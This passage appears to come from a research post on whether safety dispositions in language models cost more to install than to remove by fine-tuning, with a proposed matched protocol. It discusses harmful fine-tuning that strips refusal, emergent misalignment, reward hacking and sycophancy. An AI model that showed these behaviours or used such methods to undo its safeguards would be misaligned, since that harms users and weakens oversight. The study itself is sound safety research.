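The same kind of further training therefore tended to weaken emergent misalignment and strengthen sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a coherent strategy that gives similar answers in many situations, while reward hacking takes many different forms. To support this, they cite their finding that the KL divergence between a small and a large model's answers was about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

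Part of the effect came from further training of any kind. When Africa and Mani trained models on one of the models' own answers to each prompt, without selecting for consistency, reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, but the average reduction in emergent misalignment was only 0.8 percentage points. Sycophancy barely changed on average, which suggests that selecting answers for consistency had strengthened it.

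None of this was an attempt to remove sycophancy. A sycophantic model wrote the training answers, so many of them were probably sycophantic too. Ordinary training on correct answers might have removed the sycophancy quickly. The sycophancy test was also narrow, using only arithmetic problems to which the user had proposed a wrong answer.

Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the instruction-tuned models' earlier reinforcement learning, which the base models lacked. This fits the idea that a disposition is easier to remove when the model has already learned the alternative.

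## Why installation and removal figures are hard to compare

Typical installations and removals differ in more than whether the model has already learned the alternative. Researchers also tend to search harder for efficient removal methods than for efficient installation methods, choose easier targets for removal, stop the two operations at different thresholds, and install the safe behaviour first. Any of these differences could produce a large ratio of installation cost to removal cost even if the two operations were equally hard.

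### Would equal search shrink the ratio?

Researchers usually report the smallest run they found that removes a disposition. For installation, they usually report the size of a training run that worked, such as the 6,000 examples that misaligned GPT-4o, even though a smaller one might also have worked.

Suppose that a developer installs a disposition with 6,000 examples when 200 would have been enough. An attacker then makes 40 attempts to remove it, with 100 examples each, and one attempt succeeds. The ratio could be anything from 1.5 to 60, depending on what goes into it:

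| Comparison | Installation | Removal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working recipe against the cheapest removal | 6,000 | 100 | 60 to 1 |
| Cheapest run in both directions | 200 | 100 | 2 to 1 |
| One working recipe against all 40 removal attempts | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 40 attempts in both directions, at 200 and 100 examples | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2 to 1 |

The last two rows count examples processed, because failed attempts can reuse the same data.

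Searching harder for removals inflates the ratio even when there is no real difference to find. Imagine that any run, in either direction, needs somewhere between 100 and 900 examples, with every number equally likely. A single run then needs 500 on average, while the cheapest of n runs needs

100 + 800 / (n + 1)

which is about 120 for 40 runs. Comparing one installation run with the best of 40 removal runs would give a ratio of about 4 to 1.

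Failed runs can also reverse a ranking. The expected resources needed for one success equal the resources used per run divided by the success rate. If the 100-example removal works with one random seed in eight, and the 200-example installation with one in two, the expected totals are 800 and 400 examples. Installation then needs fewer examples per success, although each run uses twice as many.

Some evidence suggests that developers would also benefit from more search. When Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of two defences, the tuned versions damaged the models' general knowledge less than the defaults did in five of six cases. For Booster on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the drop in MMLU-Pro score shrank from 0.14 to 0.08. Hossain and colleagues were searching for resistance to attack, not for a small dataset, but the result suggests that published recipes can be much worse than the best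 available.

One argument for keeping the unequal figures is that they reflect what people do, since developers train on large datasets and someone who copies a published attack doesn't have to repeat the search behind it. The 60 to 1 ratio may therefore be more useful for forecasting misuse. But it would fall to 2 to 1 if the developer tried a smaller dataset, even though the disposition would be just as firmly fixed.

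Researchers could measure how much search contributes to the gap by giving installation and removal the same number of trials over the same range of dataset sizes, then plotting the ratio as the number of trials grows. If the ratio settled near 1, unequal search would explain most of the original gap. If it settled at 10, the gap would need another explanation.

### Are the two targets equally demanding?

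Production training installs many dispositions at once. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the public post-training recipe for Olmo 3. The paper's supervised stage used 2.15 million conversations, of which 150,000 concerned safety. Counting the whole dataset would overstate the data used to install safe behaviour by a factor of about 14.

Even the safety examples have to accomplish more than an attacker's examples, because a developer must avoid over-refusal and an attacker doesn't have to be selective.

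Installing a disposition with exceptions and boundaries may take more work than removing it everywhere. That is a difference between two targets, not evidence that training fixes dispositions weakly. Blanket refusal might take very little training to install, and an attacker who wanted to remove refusal on only one subject might have to work much harder. One could still argue that the asymmetry is real and needs no correction, since most values worth installing have exceptions and boundaries.

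Four measurements would separate the two explanations:

| | Blanket target | Selective target |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Refuse every request | Refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones |
| Removal | Answer every request | Answer requests on one subject, refuse other harmful ones |

Most published comparisons are between selective installation and blanket removal, so they change both the direction and the target. If cost depended mainly on the target, the usual ratio of installation cost to removal cost would reflect the target's complexity. A difference in cost between installation and removal for the same target would be evidence about installation and removal themselves.

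### When does removal count as finished?

An attack can make a model stop refusing, make it comply, or make it comply competently. Suppose that after training on 20 harmful examples, a model refuses 10% of harmful requests, gives evasive or off-topic answers to 30%, and tries to comply with the other 60%. Half of those attempts, or 30% of all requests, produce a useful answer. If the threshold for success is 50% of requests, 20 examples are enough to make the model stop refusing and to make it comply, but not to make it comply competently.

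Results from real tests conflict in similar ways. Hossain and colleagues found that increases in the StrongREJECT score after tampering correlated with increases on three other safety tests at 0.54, 0.66 and 0.71, so the tests would often rank two modified models differently. Rao and colleagues used StrongREJECT on models that had begun to give misaligned answers to ordinary questions. They found no strong signal and concluded that emergent misalignment has little effect on answers to harmful requests. Judged by StrongREJECT, their models had barely acquired a disposition, so there was little to remove.

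Competent compliance is the right endpoint for someone assessing the danger from a stolen or published model, and refusal for someone studying how durable a trained-in value is. Either endpoint is defensible if the same one applies in both directions, at the same depth. Depth can be expressed as a share of the gap:

share of gap closed = (current rate − starting rate) / (target rate − starting rate)

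In the earlier invented case, safety training raised refusal from 30% to 95%. If installation counts as finished at 95% but removal counts as finished when refusal falls to 50%, installation must cover the whole 65-point gap and removal only 69% of it. Requiring each to cover 90% of the gap would set the refusal thresholds at 88.5% for installation and 36.5% for removal.

This correction still depends on the scale. A model turns internal scores into probabilities, and differences between those scores correspond to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). In percentage points, 62.5% is halfway between 30% and 95%. In log-odds, moving from 30% to 62.5% covers only 36% of the distance between the two rates, and moving from 95% to 62.5% covers 64%. A threshold of half the gap in percentage points therefore requires a larger change in log-odds for removal than for installation. Computing the costs at several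 thresholds, on both scales, would show whether installation costs more at all of them or whether the asymmetry depends on the choice of threshold.

### Is removal a return to earlier behaviour?

The one-example repairs by Zhang and colleagues suggest that some cheap changes are mostly returns. They repaired three models after harmful fine-tuning, and each ended slightly below its own original rate of compliance with harmful requests:

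| Model | Before the attack | After the attack | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |

The example seems to have restored refusal rather than taught it from scratch, since Mistral stopped at 16% and Qwen at 10%, both close to their levels before the damage. The procedure that chose the example also favoured restoration, because it scored candidates partly by how close they brought the damaged model's answers to those of the original safety-trained model, measured by KL divergence.

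Guo and colleagues looked for a remaining tendency to refuse in a model that had stopped refusing after training on 100 harmless examples. They translated the model's internal state at each layer into the words it made most likely. The signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended higher. Fine-tuning apparently outweighed the tendency to refuse without erasing it.

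Two models can behave alike and still respond differently to training, so choosing models with the same starting rate doesn't solve the problem. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), a first round of fine-tuning left two behaviours at or near zero. Later training on one of them raised both. Without the first round, the same later training raised only the behaviour it targeted. A test of behaviour before the later training would have found almost no difference between the two models.

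The cost of installing or removing a disposition also depends on the stage of training at which it enters. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI systems. They gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training tokens, cut this to 9%, while documents about AIs behaving badly raised it to 51%. On a separate set of questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the documents about good behavior cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%.

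The benefit persisted after ordinary post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the post-trained model that had been trained on the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had not. This isn't a fair comparison of the two training stages, because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic content, while the documents concerned deception and power-seeking.

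The amount of data needed depended heavily on when it was used. Tice and colleagues trained one model on about 5.5 billion tokens of the good documents, spread over its whole training, and another on only 500 million, in an extra stage at the end. After the same post-training, the two models chose the misaligned action 13.2% and 15.2% of the time, respectively. A similar result took 11 times as many document tokens when they were spread out. The extra stage also replayed 500 million tokens of older data, and counting those tokens too lowers the ratio to 5.5. Tice and colleagues could train only one seed per model, so the two-point difference could be chance.

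Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that more safety data isn't always better. They pre-trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, and introduced rewritten harmful text and examples of refusal at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. Under ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when this data was introduced at 20% or 60%, even though they then saw less of it. Introducing it at the start worked best when the models generated text using a search that avoids continuations flagged as harmful. The installation cost of a given level of safety can therefore depend on how the finished model generates text.

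It is less clear that a model tends to go back to what it learned first. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and misalignment stayed near its level at the end of post-training. This counts against such a general tendency, but the new data didn't train against the aligned behaviour. When they instead fine-tuned the models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, every model became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on the good documents. Early installation had improved that model's behaviour but hadn't made it noticeably harder to corrupt.

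When a disposition takes little training to remove, researchers could use a third answer to find out how much of that ease comes from the model returning to an earlier disposition. Suppose a model first prefers answer A, and training makes it prefer B. Researchers could then train one copy to prefer A again and another to prefer C, an answer the model has seldom given at any stage. They would also need to measure how much training it takes to install C in the original model, in case C is simply hard to learn. If moving from B to C takes about as much training as installing C in the original model, and moving from B back to A takes far less, the model's history explains why B was easy to remove.

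### Does the order matter, or the content?

Researchers start from models that developers have already made safe, so safe behaviour is nearly always installed before unsafe behaviour. If the unsafe behaviour then proves easy to install, the reason could be either its content or the fact that it was installed later. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need dispositions that they can install in either order.

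Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closest to doing this. They took 100 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and reworded each 25 times to make 2,500 training examples. They used the same 2,500 prompts throughout and varied only the answers, in eleven mixtures from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. Supervised fine-tuning on these mixtures produced eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99.

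A second round of supervised fine-tuning removed all these preferences. For all eleven versions, as well as a Qwen and an OLMo model, agreement reached an even split when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. A roughly balanced dataset no larger than the original was enough, whichever party the model had favoured. This is good evidence that neither content nor order has to create a large asymmetry when the data and method are the same.

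DPO preserved much more of the old preference. A balanced dataset left the models close to where they had started, and reversing an extreme preference took a clear majority of opposing answers. After a sequence of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, four of the eleven Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions never reached an even split at any mixture. But supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate 40 times that of the other two methods (2 × 10⁻⁴ against 5 × 10⁻⁶), so their smaller steps may explain some of this apparent durability.

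Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's first preference affects how easily its final one changes. They fine-tuned Llama models on the answers of whichever party each one opposed, and measured the share of its answers that flipped. The columns separate models with two and three stages of earlier training:

| First preference | Final preference | Flipped, two stages | Flipped, three stages |
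|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | 20% | 25% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 26% | 28% |
| Neutral | Republican | 36% | 44% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 29% | 41% |
| Democratic | Republican | 35% | 62% |
| Republican | Democratic | 37% | 83% |

For both parties, preferences present from the first stage were the hardest to change. The three-stage models also support the idea that returning to an earlier preference is easier than adopting a new one. Among models that ended up Democratic, 83% of answers flipped if the model had once been Republican, compared with 41% if it had started neutral. In the two-stage models, the corresponding figures were 37% and 29%, and models that ended up Republican showed no such effect (35% and 36%). The groups also mix different training methods, so the table is better evidence that a model's history matters than of how much it matters.

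Opposite dispositions may not be equally easy to change, even when both are morally neutral. *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* (2026) examines how far assistants expand their answers beyond what the user needs. Later preference training shortened the answers of models trained to avoid saying too little, but it was less successful at bringing models trained for minimal answers to a stable middle. Long and short answers differ in more than direction, so a convincing result would need several pairs of dispositions, including pairs with no difference in length.

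### A matched protocol

One experiment could combine most of these tests. The starting model would be a base model trained on ordinary instructions, with no safety training. Researchers would choose two opposite dispositions that it shows about equally often, such as recommending the train and recommending the bus. They would write one set of questions, each with one answer for each disposition. The two answers would be equal in length and about equally predictable to the starting model. Matching length is essential because unequal lengths can create an apparent asymmetry, as Rao and colleagues found.

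Some models would learn to recommend the train 95% of the time and then be trained on answers recommending the bus until the rate was close to its original 50%. Others would do the reverse. Every stage would use the same method, the same batch size, six dataset sizes from 10 to 3,000 examples, four learning rates and five seeds. Two orders with two stages each would require 480 runs, far fewer than the 6,720 in TamperBench. The researchers should choose the learning rate on one set of test questions and measure the cost on another, since the best result from many runs on a single set will partly reflect luck.

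Running both orders can separate the effect of direction from the effect of content. Suppose installation takes 8 times as many examples as removal for the train preference, and twice as many for the bus preference. The geometric mean, √(8 × 2) = 4, is the asymmetry that both dispositions share. The remaining factor, √(8 / 2) = 2, depends on content. It raises the ratio from 4 to 8 for trains and lowers it from 4 to 2 for buses.

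Each version also needs a control run on data unrelated to trains or buses. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's preferences for particular animals shifted even during fine-tuning on data with no intended preference. Preferences that were more common at the start fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. A newly installed disposition is common when removal begins, so some of the apparent removal could be drift. The effect of the opposing data is the measured change minus the change in the control run.

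All the measures should come from the same runs, because they can give different results on whether a change has been undone. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited the weights of five models to remove refusal or shorten answers, then trained the models further. Behaviour could recover while the edit remained in place, so a log needs both behaviour and parameter distance to show what happened. It should also include unique examples, tokens, gradient steps, FLOPs, KL divergence in both directions, and excess description length wherever the method allows it.

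Each part of the protocol removes a particular confound and leaves something behind:

| Element | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored answers of equal length | Differences in the amount and form of the data | One answer may still be a clearer example than the other |
| Same method and number of trials | Unequal search | The method may suit one direction better |
| Threshold set as a share of the gap | Unequal endpoints | Dependence on the judge and the scale |
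| One capability floor, relative to the original model | Changes that work by damaging the model | Damage to skills outside the test |
| Five seeds | Conclusions based on one lucky run | Rare successes that a persistent attacker would find |
| Neutral dispositions in both orders | Confusion of direction with content | Uncertainty about whether the result extends to refusal |
| Control run on unrelated data | Drift | Drift that only appears with relevant data |
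| All measures from the same runs | Choice of the most flattering unit | Real disagreement between the units |

The protocol can't test removal on a model with no earlier behaviour to return to, because a model has to acquire a disposition before it can lose it. Adding a third answer, such as recommending the bicycle, would measure how much the return to earlier behaviour contributes but wouldn't eliminate that contribution. Testing dispositions installed during pre-training would take much more compute, since each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 H100 hours.

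Selective refusal is also hard to pair with a realistic opposite. A model that answers harmful requests and refuses harmless ones is useful as an experimental control, but it isn't what any attacker wants. The neutral experiment would therefore show whether removal is easier than installation in general, and a separate experiment with blanket and selective targets would be needed to measure how much refusal adds to any difference.

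Liu and colleagues already have several of the necessary parts: mirrored answers, a fixed set of prompts, both orders, and repeats of their main training sequences with two additional seeds. Their removal experiments varied the mixture of answers but not the number of examples, so they don't show the minimum number of examples needed to install or remove a disposition. Repeating both stages with 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, and the same search over learning rates, would be a fairly small extension of their study and would measure both numbers on the same models.
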